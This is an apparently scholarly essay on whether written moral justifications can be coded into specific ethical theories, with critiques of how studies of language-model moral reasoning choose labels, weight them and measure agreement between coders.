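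One of the experiments did narrow the options. On one reading of Kant, an act is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone did it, as using the hook would if the fish disappeared. To test this reading, Levine and colleagues gave John a tour boat and a new engine oil that would increase his profits. If all the fishermen used the oil too, the fish would die, but the tours would be as profitable as ever. Acceptance still fell from 71% to 42% when the others wanted the oil. Participants were apparently thinking about what would happen to everybody, which fits rule utilitarianism or contractualism better than this reading of Kant. However, the experiment needed a purpose-built story and more than 500 people to provide evidence against one version of one theory. The result also describes the group, so a coder could not use it to identify which theory any single participant held.

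### Questions that would separate the theories

A researcher who can talk to the writer can ask questions that help distinguish between theories. Each row below pairs two theories that fit the promise sentence with a question on which their supporters would tend to disagree.

| Theories A and B | Follow-up question | Answer that favours A | Answer that favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism | If you knew for certain that breaking this promise would do slightly more good, would keeping it be right? | No, though I could forgive someone for keeping it. | Yes, because we all do better with a rule that has no such exception. |
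| Rule utilitarianism, Kantian deontology | If a society without promises were just as happy as ours, would it still be wrong to break yours? | No. | Yes, I'd be making an exception of myself. |
| Rule utilitarianism, contractualism | Would you accept a rule that cost a few people dearly but gave many others small benefits that added up to more? | Yes, if the total is higher. | No, those few could reasonably object. |
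| Rule utilitarianism, virtue ethics | Why does it matter to be someone others can rely on? | Because life goes better for everyone when people are reliable. | Because that's part of being a good person. |
| Kantian deontology, contractualism | Could it be wrong to break a promise you made only to yourself? | Yes, I owe myself respect too. | No, there is nobody I'd have to justify it to. |
| Kantian deontology, virtue ethics | If someone keeps her promises on principle but always wishes she could break them, has she fallen short? | No, she does the right thing for the right reason. | Yes, a trustworthy person wouldn't keep wishing that. |
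| Contractualism, virtue ethics | Is breaking a promise wrong because it is untrustworthy, or untrustworthy because it wrongs someone? | It's untrustworthy because it wrongs someone. | It's wrong because it is untrustworthy. |

The first question includes "if you knew for certain" to separate criterion from procedure. Without those words, an act utilitarian could answer that she would keep the promise because she doesn't trust her own calculations, and her answer would read like a rule utilitarian's.

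The question about promises to oneself is the weakest, since Kantians disagree about whether such promises bind. More fundamentally, Kantians and contractualists are hard to tell apart because both can appeal to agreement. Parfit (2002) quotes Kant's explanation that a lying promise is wrong because the person deceived "cannot possibly agree" to being treated that way. A writer who says "she never agreed to be used like that" could be following Kant or thinking of what people can justify to one another. Even an appeal to respect may not rule out utilitarians, since Railton doubts that respect for persons can settle any basic dispute between consequentialists and deontologists.

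Derek Parfit later argued that the best versions of three theories coincide. He claimed that the principles nobody could reasonably reject are also the ones that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, and the ones whose universal acceptance would make things go best. If he is right, people who held those versions would give the same verdict on any case a researcher could invent, so the researcher could tell them apart only by asking *why* an act is wrong. Most people who write justifications have not refined their theories this far, so asking about cases should still help.

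### Whether rule utilitarianism is a separate theory

The question in the first row can't distinguish act from rule utilitarians if they have to give the same answer. David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that in some versions of these theories they do. If breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it in some unusual situation, then a rule of keeping promises except in that situation would do more good than a rule of always keeping them. Adding an exception for every such case eventually produces a rule that requires exactly what act utilitarianism requires. Lyons's argument covers universalization and the simplest kinds of rule utilitarianism, but not theories in which people have to learn the rules and live by them.

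Hooker's theory is of that second kind. In one formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the greatest expected value. Teaching a code reduces its net value, and teaching a complicated code reduces it more. In Hooker's example, a simple code has value *n* once accepted, and a more complicated one has value *n* + 5. If teaching them reduces these values by 1 and 7 respectively, the simple code is better, with *n* − 1 against *n* − 2. The best code will therefore lack many of the exceptions that Lyons's argument needs, and it will sometimes forbid an act that would have done slightly more good. In those cases, act and rule utilitarians disagree.

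The usual reply is that rule-consequentialism avoids collapse only by becoming incoherent. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* presents the objection that, if the rules are right because utility is the only thing good in itself, it is odd to follow them when breaking them would produce more utility. Hooker instead defends the theory on the grounds that it explains and unifies the moral rules people already find convincing, which requires no prior commitment to maximising the good. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argues that this defence does not resolve the dilemma between collapse and inconsistency, and Hooker (2026) is still answering both objections in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*.

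A coder doesn't have to settle this dispute. People can hold incoherent theories, so the label could still fit someone who gives rule-utilitarian answers even if the theory were incoherent. Collapse into act utilitarianism would be a reason to withhold the label, because it would leave no separate set of verdicts for the label to describe. If Hooker is right about the effort of teaching rules, the label describes something real, but the difference shows only in cases where breaking the rule would do more good, and the promise sentence doesn't cover those.

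### Consequentializing

In a more radical version of the third premise, a consequentialist can accept all of other people's verdicts as well as the considerations behind them. To *consequentialize* a theory is to build a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts on acts, or nearly the same. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore are leading figures in this work. The basic method is to count whatever makes acts wrong in the original theory as a bad feature of outcomes. If breaking promises is wrong, an outcome that contains a broken promise is worse for that reason. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes the view that each person should count her own lies as infinitely bad.

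Promises show why the phrase "her own" is needed. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one himself. Most people think he should keep his promise, yet two broken promises are surely worse than one. Consequentializers usually respond by ranking the outcomes from Abe's position. They say he has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his.

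Portmore hopes to keep what is attractive about consequentialism while avoiding utilitarianism's most implausible verdicts. Dreier is more sceptical and concludes that the difference between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant, much like the difference between 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. The method also works in reverse, since a philosopher can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. A guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, defends the claim in its title. If that is correct, coders who must pick one of the two labels are choosing between theories that can both be true.

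Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that the method has limits. Brown requires a consequentialist theory to have exactly one ranking of possible outcomes, and to count an act as right if and only if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Brown then proves that three kinds of theory cannot meet this requirement. One kind gives different people different aims, as Abe's morality does. Brown thinks ranking outcomes separately for each person doesn't help, because there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise. Another kind allows moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Dreier answers that theories with dilemmas are implausible anyway.

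The third kind includes theories that permit any act that is good enough. On one such theory, an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best available act would. When the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the option worth 100 is permissible and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the options worth 100 and 80 are both permissible. No single ranking gives both results, because a ranking that places 100 far enough above 80 to make 100 right and 80 wrong in the first case also makes 80 wrong in the second.

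These limits can help a coder only when the text mentions a feature that resists consequentializing. Two examples are "I wouldn't break my word even to stop two other people from breaking theirs" and "whatever I do now, I'll have done something wrong." Justifications like "I can't go, I promised," which mention no such feature, are far more common.

Coders can sometimes still distinguish a theory from its consequentialized version, because consequentializing matches the theory's verdicts, while a justification also offers an explanation. Brown deliberately leaves explanation out of the definition of consequentialism. Ross held that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break them. A consequentializer such as Portmore reverses the order and explains the wrongness by what the agent ought to prefer. A coder who reads "it would be wrong, and that's why I'd hate to see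 it happen" has evidence for Ross's order, even though both views give the same verdict. But this evidence helps only if the codebook defines its labels by explanations, and few people state the order of their reasons without being asked.

### "That would be cowardly"

Suppose the nurse from the earlier example, whose colleague came to work drunk, writes, "Saying nothing would be cowardly." Courage is a virtue, so a coder will be tempted to choose virtue ethics.

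Virtue ethics differs from other theories by making character basic, but supporters of every theory use words like "cowardly". A Kantian who calls the nurse cowardly may mean that fear is keeping her from her duty. A utilitarian can value courage because brave people prevent harm. Some consequentialists also think that good character is valuable in itself and count it as part of a good outcome, so even a writer who cares about courage for its own sake may not be a virtue ethicist.

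Asking the nurse what makes silence cowardly is a more useful test than asking whether silence would still be wrong if reporting the colleague achieved nothing. A virtue ethicist could answer "no" to the second question, because in the tradition that comes from Aristotle, a brave person takes risks for something worthwhile, and taking them for nothing is rash. If the nurse answers the first question by saying that patients could get hurt while she protects herself, silence is wrong mainly because of the harm, and "cowardly" describes her motive for allowing it. If she says that she has a duty to report and would be shirking it out of fear, the duty is the more basic reason. Only an answer in which courage itself explains why she should speak up favours virtue ethics over the other theories, and it is hard for her to give that answer in one sentence without sounding as if she has nothing more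 to say.

The code "mentions a virtue or vice" fits her first sentence without any follow-up.

### A promise and a harm

Justifications often contain more than one reason, as in "I promised I'd pick her up, and she'd be stranded if I didn't." A coder who can assign several labels will probably label the first half deontological and the second utilitarian, and a reader would naturally conclude that the writer mixes two theories.

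However, someone who accepted both theories would contradict herself, because an act utilitarian thinks that *only* well-being makes acts right and a deontologist denies it. Ross's pluralism consistently includes a duty to keep promises and a duty to prevent harm, both of which the writer mentions. Ross also recommended weighing such duties case by case, which many people seem to do when they go back and forth between reasons. His theory therefore accounts for the whole sentence, whereas the mixture requires two inconsistent theories.

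This matters for scores such as Samway and colleagues' CDGap, which would put the sentence at 0, halfway between consequentialism and deontology. A Rossian's reasoning would often score near 0 too, even though Ross's theory is not a midpoint between the two.

Rivals to Ross's view can also explain the sentence. A rule utilitarian can support one rule about keeping promises and another about helping people in trouble. An act utilitarian can treat the whole sentence as one reason, because the promise explains why the woman has made no other plans and would be stranded. A researcher could separate these views by removing one reason at a time, asking whether the writer would still have a reason to go if a neighbour could drive her home just as easily, and whether the risk of her being stranded would be a reason if there had been no promise. Answering yes to both would suggest that each consideration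 counts by itself. The researcher could then ask whether anything explains why both matter. "People need to be able to make plans" would point towards rule utilitarianism, and "no, they just do" towards Ross.

Even that last answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ross believed that there is no deeper principle, while the writer may never have looked for one. Most people who cite several reasons could reason as Ross describes without having any view on whether a deeper principle explains those reasons.

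### What can be rescued

One reply to the underdetermination argument is that its conclusion is too weak to matter. A symptom doesn't determine which disease a patient has either, but doctors still learn from symptoms. If utilitarians give a certain reason more often than other people do, giving that reason is evidence that the writer is a utilitarian.

This is correct, but how probable a theory becomes once a writer gives a certain reason also depends on how common the theory is among the writers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of utilitarians would give the reason in some case, and so would 30% of everyone else. In a philosophy seminar where half the members are utilitarians, giving the reason raises the probability that someone is a utilitarian from 50% to 67%. In a population where one person in ten is a utilitarian, it raises the probability from 10% to only 18%, so a coder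 who applied the label would be wrong about four times out of five. Utilitarians are probably rarer still in the general public if, as the psychologists mentioned earlier suspect, few people outside philosophy apply a theory at all. To estimate the real figures, researchers would need writers whose theories they knew from some other source.

Broad labels can therefore be justified as probable when the theories are common and lead people to give different reasons. The promise sentence is little help in choosing between theories, because a rule utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist might all be about equally likely to write it.

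The argument does not apply if a label names only a family of reasons, the more modest reading described earlier. "Mentions consequences", "mentions a promise" and "mentions a character trait" can all still be used, and the sentence about the stranded woman can have two codes without contradiction. "Consequentialist" and "deontological" can also be used if the codebook says they name kinds of reasons. Universalization needs its own code because it combines a general rule with the outcome of everyone following it, and a coder who had to file it under rules or outcomes would be guessing. "Rule utilitarian", "Kantian" and "contractualist" do not work as family names, because these theories share a reason and differ in the explanation behind it.

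Researchers can justify those narrower labels only with more text from the writer. The extra text helps if it includes the right information, such as what the writer would do if the reason were absent, or why she thinks it matters. Juan's second answer was more useful than another page about Linda would have been. Researchers cannot question people whose survey answers were archived 20 years ago, but they can ask a language model all seven questions in the table within minutes.

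Follow-up questions may lead people to invent a theory to satisfy the interviewer. Hauser and colleagues found that many people could not explain a contrast between their own verdicts, and a helpful question might have supplied an explanation that had played no part in those verdicts. It is safer to begin with "Why does that matter?" and leave the table's more pointed questions for later. A researcher can also ask about several cases, since someone who has just made up a principle will have trouble applying it consistently. Some people will answer that they don't know why promises matter and just think everyone should keep them. The coder should then record an appeal to a promise and leave the theory blank.

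## How the choice of labels shapes the result

Before anyone codes a text, the researchers choose which theories to list in the codebook, which reasons to file under each, and how many labels one text can have. They also decide whether a coder can record an appeal to a promise without assigning it to a theory. Different choices can change the reported percentages even when the texts stay the same.

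### The MoralLens study

Samway and colleagues document the labelling choices in their scheme, MoralLens, in enough detail for a reader to see how those choices affect the result. They gave 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car to 85 models and collected 425,600 responses, averaging 136 words each. The April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned each response an average of 1.72 of the scheme's 16 rationales.

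The F1 score of about 0.82 rests on a small human check. Two graduate students in machine learning labelled the responses, one labelling 64 and the other eight of those 64. On the shared eight, their agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.808. But at the study's average number of labels per response, eight responses would have only about 14 labels in total, so most of the 16 rationales could have appeared at most once. The students also used the same list of rationales as Gemini, so their labels can show whether Gemini finds egalitarian reasons where a person would, but not whether egalitarian reasons are deontological.

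The main result is a difference in CDGap, the consequentialist share of the labels minus the deontological share:

| Dilemmas about | Model reasons first | Model decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Average | 0.052 | 0.230 |

The average for reasoning before a choice is 0.052, which is slightly on the consequentialist side of zero, although Samway and colleagues say that such reasoning favours deontology. Without the age dilemmas, the average would be −0.052, so the direction in which the models lean before choosing depends on how many questions about age the researchers included. The difference between the two columns is much more consistent. It has the same direction in all four rows and is always at least 0.14.

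Asking models to decide before reasoning changed their decisions as well as their reasons. On a scale from 0 (always save the smaller group) to 1 (always save the larger), models scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first, so the two sets of texts often defend different choices. The prompts also differed slightly. The researchers renamed the "Scratchpad" section "Reasoning" in the decide-first version because models kept filling in the scratchpad before giving a decision, whatever the instructions.

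More deliberation does not always make the labels more deontological. Samway and colleagues compared six models trained to write long reasoning traces with their closest ordinary counterparts, and five of the six were labelled more consequentialist.

### Sorting reasons into theories

All these scores depend on which theory each rationale is assigned to. "Save the Vulnerable" counts as deontological, and Gemini's prompt described it only as prioritising whoever is more vulnerable. A *prioritarian*, a consequentialist who thinks a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, would give the same reason. Another rationale, "Max Hope", is to save the weaker person to improve the chance of everyone surviving, and it counts as consequentialist. The right label for "save the frail man" therefore depends on a further reason that the model may not have written down.

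The deontological labels also include "egalitarianism", the rationale that everyone is morally equal, but utilitarians count everyone equally too. In the MoralLens data, models that gave egalitarian reasons more often also tended to save the larger group more often. That would make sense if some of them were arguing that five lives count for more than one because every life counts the same, which is a utilitarian argument. However, the correlation is across whole models, so it can't show that the two ideas occur in the same responses.

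The label "Pick Randomly" is the strangest case. One model, which had to choose between two criminals and two women, wrote that nothing favoured either group from "a utilitarian perspective (saving the most lives without bias)" and that the choice was essentially random. The answer was labelled "Egalitarianism" and "Pick Randomly", which gives it a score of −1, the most deontological possible.

A person who thinks that only the number of lives matters can get opposite scores for the same ethical view. If she must choose between saving one person and saving five, she saves the five and gets the label "Max Number of Lives", for a score of +1. If the choice is between one person and another, she says that it makes no difference and tosses a coin, for a score of −1. Samway and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test were more consequentialist when the groups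 differed in size and more deontological when they did not. They conclude that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation. They may be right, but models that were better at applying a single utilitarian view would produce the same pattern.

At least one rationale seems misplaced in the other direction. "Max Past Contribution", which favours whoever has already done more for society, counts as consequentialist, although saving someone adds nothing to their past contributions. It fits Ross's duty of gratitude more closely.

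Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some rationales could belong to either theory, and that what they call consequentialism is often only act utilitarianism. A rule utilitarian might think the car should obey the law because life goes better when people generally obey it. This reasoning would get the label "Appeal to Law" and count as deontological.

### One answer, four scores

When a judge model can list several labels, researchers also have to decide how much each one counts. Samway and colleagues told Gemini to put the most relevant label first. They weighted each label by the inverse of its position, so the first counted 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3.

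Suppose an answer's labels are "Max Number of Lives", "Egalitarianism" and "Save the Vulnerable", in that order. The consequentialist weight is 1 and the deontological weight is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, out of a total of 11/6. So:

CDGap = 6/11 − 5/11 = 1/11 ≈ +0.09

The same labels get different scores under other rules. The last column shows an answer with only one label of each kind, which is closer in length to Gemini's average list.

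| Rule | Consequentialist, deontological, deontological | Consequentialist, deontological |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first label counts | +1 | +1 |
| Inverse rank | +0.09 | +0.33 |
| Half for the first, the rest share the other half | 0 | 0 |
| All labels count equally | −0.33 | 0 |

These rules are all reasonable, but they suit different questions. Counting only the first label helps identify the main reason, while counting all labels equally helps show which considerations come up at all. The results can differ widely. The DeepSeek traces, for example, mentioned duty much more often than they relied on it. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell which of these it measures.

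The effect of sorting a label differently also depends on how the labels are weighted. In another MoralLens example, a model saved two homeless people instead of two executives, partly because homeless people may lack the resources to recover from an injury. The labels were "Egalitarianism", "Save the Underprivileged", "Save the Vulnerable" and "Pick Randomly". All four count as deontological, so the score is −1 under any of the weighting rules. A prioritarian could reasonably count "Save the Underprivileged" and "Save the Vulnerable" as consequentialist, which would change the score to −0.2 with inverse-rank weights and to 0 with equal weights.

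The crudest format offers two labels and lets the model choose only one. A prompt from *Where Paths Split* (2026) requires the model to give a verdict and then a single sentence that starts by naming either deontology or utilitarianism as its perspective. This suits the study, which aims to steer models between the two theories. The label would be worthless as a description of how a model reasons, because an answer based on friendship or courage would still have to name one of the two theories.

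### Dividing 100 points

A more flexible format lets the judge split its verdict among several theories. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, divide 100 points among five theories for each step of a model's reasoning. The theories, taken from the MoReBench benchmark, were Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism, and David Gauthier's contractarianism, in which morality consists of the rules that self-interested people would agree to. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote the 14,384 steps, four per answer.

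Giving each step a single label would have hidden how rarely one theory stood out. The leading theory's median score was 35, and it received more than half the points in only 8% of steps.

However, Huang and colleagues then treat the theory with the most points as the dominant one and report that it changes in 55% to 58% of the moves from one step to the next. With margins this thin, a change may mean very little. In one step, the judge gave deontology 33 points, utilitarianism 34 and virtue ethics 33, so the step counts as utilitarian.

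The judge also has to divide 100 points among the five theories even when a text draws on none of them. In one scenario, a person refuses to fetch some chocolate because it is Hershey's. In the second step of its answer, Qwen wrote that one person wants a snack and the other may have a personal preference. It is hard to find any moral theory in that step, but the judge gave each theory 20 points, as it might for a text that draws on all five. Huang and colleagues list this answer among those whose dominant theory changed at every step. Contractualism had the most points both before and after the tie, so the tie must have counted as a change of theory.

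They also scored each theory separately out of 100, using a slightly different list of theories. For GPT-5's third step, consequentialism averaged 76 and deontology 68, and no theory averaged below 50. When the theories shared a single budget of points, utilitarianism averaged 28 for essentially the same texts. The leading theory also differed between the two formats in three of the 12 combinations of model and step. But utilitarian or consequentialist reasoning came first at the third step for all three models in both formats, so that finding does not depend on the format.

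The definitions of the labels matter as much as the format. In a pilot, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, chose one label for the last step of each of 1,799 answers by six OpenAI models. It chose contractualism most often, for 35.5% of the answers. The prompt defined contractualism as prioritising "relationships, empathy, and protection of vulnerable individuals". Huang and colleagues note that this is closer to care ethics than to Scanlon's theory. The main study used a definition closer to Scanlon's, and contractualism was not the most common label at any step for any of the three models. The judge, the format and most of the models had also changed, so the definition may not fully explain the difference. Still, a reader who saw only the names of the labels could have taken the pilot as evidence that these models reason like Scanlon.

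### Longer lists and different lists

Adding theories does not necessarily help, because a longer list creates more ways for a text to fall between two labels. Hota and Jokinen gave six dilemmas to five open models, ten times each, and a single human annotator assigned one of seven codes to each answer. They conclude that the models shift between frameworks and have no coherent moral outlook.

Some of that shifting may come from the codes. In one dilemma, a maid of honour learns that the groom is an embezzler. One answer was to tell the bride because silence would betray her trust, and it got the virtue code. Another was to tell her because silence would harm her and an honest relationship matters more than legal concerns, and it got the care code. In a dilemma about a biased algorithm, an answer that put fairness above personal gain was coded as deontology, while an answer in favour of ensuring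 fairness and correcting the bias was coded as justice. A codebook that combined virtue with care, and deontology with justice, would have given both answers in each pair the same code.

The pragmatism code has the opposite effect on utilitarianism. Its definition includes "minimizing harm", which was part of the definition of act utilitarianism in GPT-4o mini's pilot prompt. Moving answers about minimizing harm to a separate code lowers the utilitarian share without any change in the texts. But some differences between the dilemmas were real. All five models gave mostly utilitarian reasons for diverting a hospital's power to save more than 50 people on a collapsing bridge, and no plausible change to the list of labels would turn those reasons into appeals to character.

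*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) applied three typologies to the same models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1: the division between consequentialism and deontology, Kohlberg's stages, and Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers, who used no judge model, summarised the reasons the models gave in five dilemmas and also had the models rate themselves.

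Neuman and colleagues point out that one answer can have a label in each typology. A model that refuses to push a man off a footbridge may cite a rule against killing, express concern about harm and appeal to universal rights. These labels are compatible because they describe different aspects of the answer. Problems arise when someone translates between typologies. Neuman and colleagues describe care and fairness as oriented towards outcomes, while Samway and colleagues classify fairness as deontological. A model whose answers constantly mention fairness could look consequentialist in one study and deontological in the other.

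Even within one typology, a summary can leave out the reason a model gave. All eight models said that Heinz may steal the drug for his dying wife, and Neuman and colleagues see a strong consequentialist tendency in this. Yet they summarise Claude's reason as the right to life taking priority, which fits their own definition of deontological reasoning as the kind that emphasises duties, rights or prohibitions.

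The self-ratings raise a different problem because the questions fixed the form of the answers. Each model had to estimate what percentage of its difficult moral decisions belonged to each of Kohlberg's stages, and the models assigned most of their decisions to the top two. A model could report that the stages did not apply only by rejecting the question. Neuman and colleagues sensibly treat the percentages as evidence of how models present themselves, not of their moral development.

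### "Other", "mixed" and "no theory"

A text can fail to fit a list of theories in several ways. It may give a reason that belongs to no theory on the list, or reasons from several theories with none clearly dominant. It may state a verdict without a reason. It may also give one clear reason that several theories share, as most sentences about promises do. A codebook needs a separate option for each case so that readers can tell which one occurred.

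Researchers often use one label for different kinds of text that fit no single theory. In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini could answer "NONE", which they explain covered both texts that were too abstract and texts that mixed theories without a dominant one. Hota and Jokinen have a code for moral conflict, but their example firmly recommends silence because of a confidentiality agreement and the risk of legal trouble, and shows no sign of conflict. MoralLens has an "Other" option for responses that match none of the 16 rationales, but no option for a rationale that matches both theories.

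If a codebook has no label for texts that don't indicate a theory, every text will appear to have one, because the coder must pick a theory each time. Suppose that out of 100 justifications, 20 are clearly utilitarian, 20 are clearly deontological, and 60 say only that somebody made a promise. A coder who has to choose will probably call the 60 deontological. The study would then report that 80% of people reason as deontologists, although only 20% of the texts support that label.

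Adding an option does not ensure that a coder will use it. GPT-4o mini answered "NONE" for 12 of the 1,799 texts (0.7%). The prompt included an instruction to classify the framework used in the text, which assumes that there is one, and no rule for when to answer "NONE". Huang and colleagues infer from the result that models generally write moral reasoning with an identifiable framework. They could be right, but a coder that always chose the nearest theory would have produced much the same figure.

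Newer models also tend to choose the familiar labels when they classify their own answers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had each pick a framework for its answer from six options, one of which was "other". Utilitarian and deontological together made up at least 75% of the choices. Switching on a model's reasoning mode changed its label in 9% to 19% of scenarios and its verdict in 1% to 9%. But when Madur asked the same question three times in the same mode, the label varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and the verdict in no more than 7, so some of the apparent effect of reasoning is probably noise.

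### What a coarse scheme can still support

There is a good defence of coarse labels. If researchers publish the list, apply it to every text in the same way and report only differences, it hardly matters whether "deontological" is the best name for eight of the rationales. A critic of the MoralLens sorting still has to explain why CDGap was higher in all four kinds of dilemma when models decided first, since the dilemmas, the judge and the list were the same both times.

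The defence works only if nothing else about the texts affects the score, but the number of reasons they give might. Suppose a model reasons before deciding, and its answer mentions the number of lives, then equality, then vulnerability, and scores +0.09. When the model is asked to decide first, its answer mentions only the number of lives and scores +1. The model now looks far more consequentialist, although its main reason has not changed. Repeating the comparison with only the first label would show that the number of reasons caused the difference, since both answers would then score +1.

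The defence is weaker for comparisons between different dilemmas. When two groups are the same size, saving either one saves the same number of lives, so a utilitarian has few reasons to give except those that MoralLens classifies as deontological. Applying the list consistently does not help, because the list itself creates part of the difference between dilemmas.

If researchers report a count for each of the 16 rationales as well as the two totals, readers can check how much a result depends on the sorting. They can move "Save the Vulnerable" to the consequentialist side, leave out "Pick Randomly", and see whether the difference remains.

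## What agreement between coders shows

Moving a rationale from one theory to another helps only if the coder found the right rationales. To check this, researchers usually have two or more coders label the same texts and report how well the labels match. They can choose among several measures of agreement, and the same labels may score as near-perfect on one measure and no better than guessing on another.

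### Measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of texts that two coders label the same way. It can be high without careful reading if the codebook has few labels or if one label fits almost every text.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the labels would match if each coder used every label as often as before but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

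*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of coders, and with numerical scores it can count a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 1 and a 2. With two coders and unordered labels, its value is almost the same as kappa's. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gives the conventional thresholds of 0.67 for acceptable agreement and 0.80 for good agreement.

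*Jaccard overlap* suits schemes like MoralLens, in which one text can have several labels. It is the number of labels both coders assigned, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. If one coder chooses "Max Number of Lives" and "Egalitarianism" and the other chooses "Max Number of Lives" and "Save the Vulnerable", the overlap is 1/3. Jaccard overlap doesn't correct for chance agreement, so two careless coders who add "Max Number of Lives" to everything will always show some overlap.

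*Cosine similarity* compares two sets of scores, such as two ways of dividing 100 points among five theories. For scores *a* and *b*:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅b₅) / (√(a₁² + … + a₅²) × √(b₁² + … + b₅²))

Cosine similarity is 1 when two coders divide their points in identical proportions and 0 when no theory gets points from both. It doesn't correct for chance either, so two coders who both spread their points over all five theories will get a high cosine almost regardless of what they think of the text.

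### When one label dominates

Suppose two coders read 100 justifications about promises, and each of them calls 95 deontological and five utilitarian.

| | Coder B: deontological | Coder B: utilitarian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: deontological | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Coder A: utilitarian | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90% of the texts. But each gives the more common label to 95% of the texts, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each coder had used the two labels equally often and they had still agreed on 90% of the texts, the expected agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa would have been 0.80.

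Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. There is a real case in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). The study used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, rewrote the posts in ways meant to leave the moral conflict unchanged, and the researchers tested whether other models then changed their verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites by answering five yes-or-no questions. They both always agreed that the conflict was unchanged, which leaves kappa undefined. The other four questions gave these results (the last column follows from the others):

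| Question | Agreement | Kappa | "Yes" answers, reviewers 1 and 2 | Texts where both gave the rarer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the intended feature change? | 98% | 0.00 | 100 and 98 | 0 |
| Were there unintended changes? | 75% | −0.04 | 19 and 8 | 1 |
| Is the text coherent? | 96% | 0.32 | 99 and 95 | 1 |
| Does it pass overall? | 94% | −0.02 | 99 and 95 | 0 |

On the first question, one coder said yes every time, so the agreement expected by chance was 1 × 0.98 = 0.98, the same as the observed agreement. Kappa is always 0 when one coder gives the same answer every time and the other disagrees at least once. Two disagreements in 100 are not a concern here.

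The paradox doesn't account for the second row, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use it to explain the whole pattern. One reviewer found unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in eight, but only one rewrite was flagged by both, and chance alone would have produced one or two. The reviewers apparently had different ideas of what counted as an unintended change, and they still reached 75% agreement because both usually answered no.

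The last two rows show how unstable kappa becomes when one answer is rare. The reviewers said yes equally often in both rows, but kappa is −0.02 where they agreed on no failing texts and 0.32 where they agreed on one.

Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement depends less on how common each label is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question only 11.8% of the time, and their answers gave a kappa of 0.411 but an AC1 of 0.846. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason, while *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside kappa and alpha.

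Leaving kappa out is risky, because AC1 would be about 0.89 for the two coders of promises even though they never agreed that a text was utilitarian. It would be about 0.67 for the reviewers' answers on unintended changes. Whether that matters depends on what the labels are for. A researcher who wants to know only what share of the justifications is deontological gets 95% from either coder, because the disagreements cancel out. If she wants to know *which* people reason as utilitarians, the two coders identify entirely different people, and the kappa of −0.05 correctly reflects this problem. The simplest solution is to print the table of counts so readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

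Percent agreement and kappa can also differ widely because they were calculated on different sets of texts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on choosing the better of two answers. On one benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, matched people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. If the two possible verdicts were equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people had called ties, but kappa apparently includes them.

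### Verdicts coded by GPT-4.1 mini

In another part of the Reddit study, models gave advice in their own words, and GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, labelled each answer as blaming the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or as giving no verdict. Two people labelled a sample, which contained 59 answers after the researchers removed duplicates.

| Coders | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 67.8% | 0.588 |
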